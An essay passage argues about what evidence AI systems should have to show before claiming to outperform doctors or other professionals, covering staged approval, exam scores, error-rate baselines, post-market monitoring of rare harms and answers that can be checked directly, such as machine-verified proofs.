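Doctors do not have to outperform other doctors in a randomised trial before seeing patients, so requiring such a trial of an AI system can seem unfair. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts are not necessarily against AI prescribing, but want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who go through years of education, testing and training.

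This comparison is fair for permission to practise, and it supports using something like Utah's stages rather than a large trial. A new doctor also starts under close supervision and gradually gets more freedom. But a medical licence only certifies that a doctor is competent. A surgeon who advertised better patient survival than every other surgeon in the state would need figures to prove it, and so should a company that makes the same claim about its AI.

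An AI system's exam results should also require more supporting evidence than a person's. A person who passes a medical exam has nearly always spent years with patients as well, so the score is a sign of abilities the exam did not test. An AI system can get the same score without those abilities. The chatbots in the Oxford study, for example, were good at diagnosing written cases but of little use to the people who consulted them.

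The objection does expose a double standard about mistakes. A regulator that required an AI system to make no errors might keep out one that made half as many as the doctors. Regulators should measure the doctors' error rate too, and base the limit for AI on it.

### Rare harms and answers that anyone can check

Critics are also right that trials miss rare harms. Billing records, not trials, revealed the extra bile duct injuries in robotic gallbladder surgery. So a claim that AI is more reliable than professionals across a whole field needs continued monitoring as well as trials. Monitoring can't replace trials, because it is open to confounding. In most fields, collecting this evidence will take years, but companies can make narrower claims in the meantime.

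For some tasks, none of this is necessary to accept an answer, because anyone can check it. If a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof, the proof is correct no matter who or what wrote it. A system that is usually wrong can still be useful for such work. If each attempt costs $5, one in ten succeeds and checking is nearly free, a correct answer costs about $50 on average. A claim that the system is better than mathematicians would still require a comparison of how many problems each can solve.

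Direct checks cover less than they may seem to. A proof checker can't detect whether someone has stated the problem correctly, and a program that passes all its tests may fail on an untested input. In medicine, a pharmacist can quickly check whether two drugs on a list interact dangerously, but it may take weeks to learn whether a patient with chest pain was right to go home.
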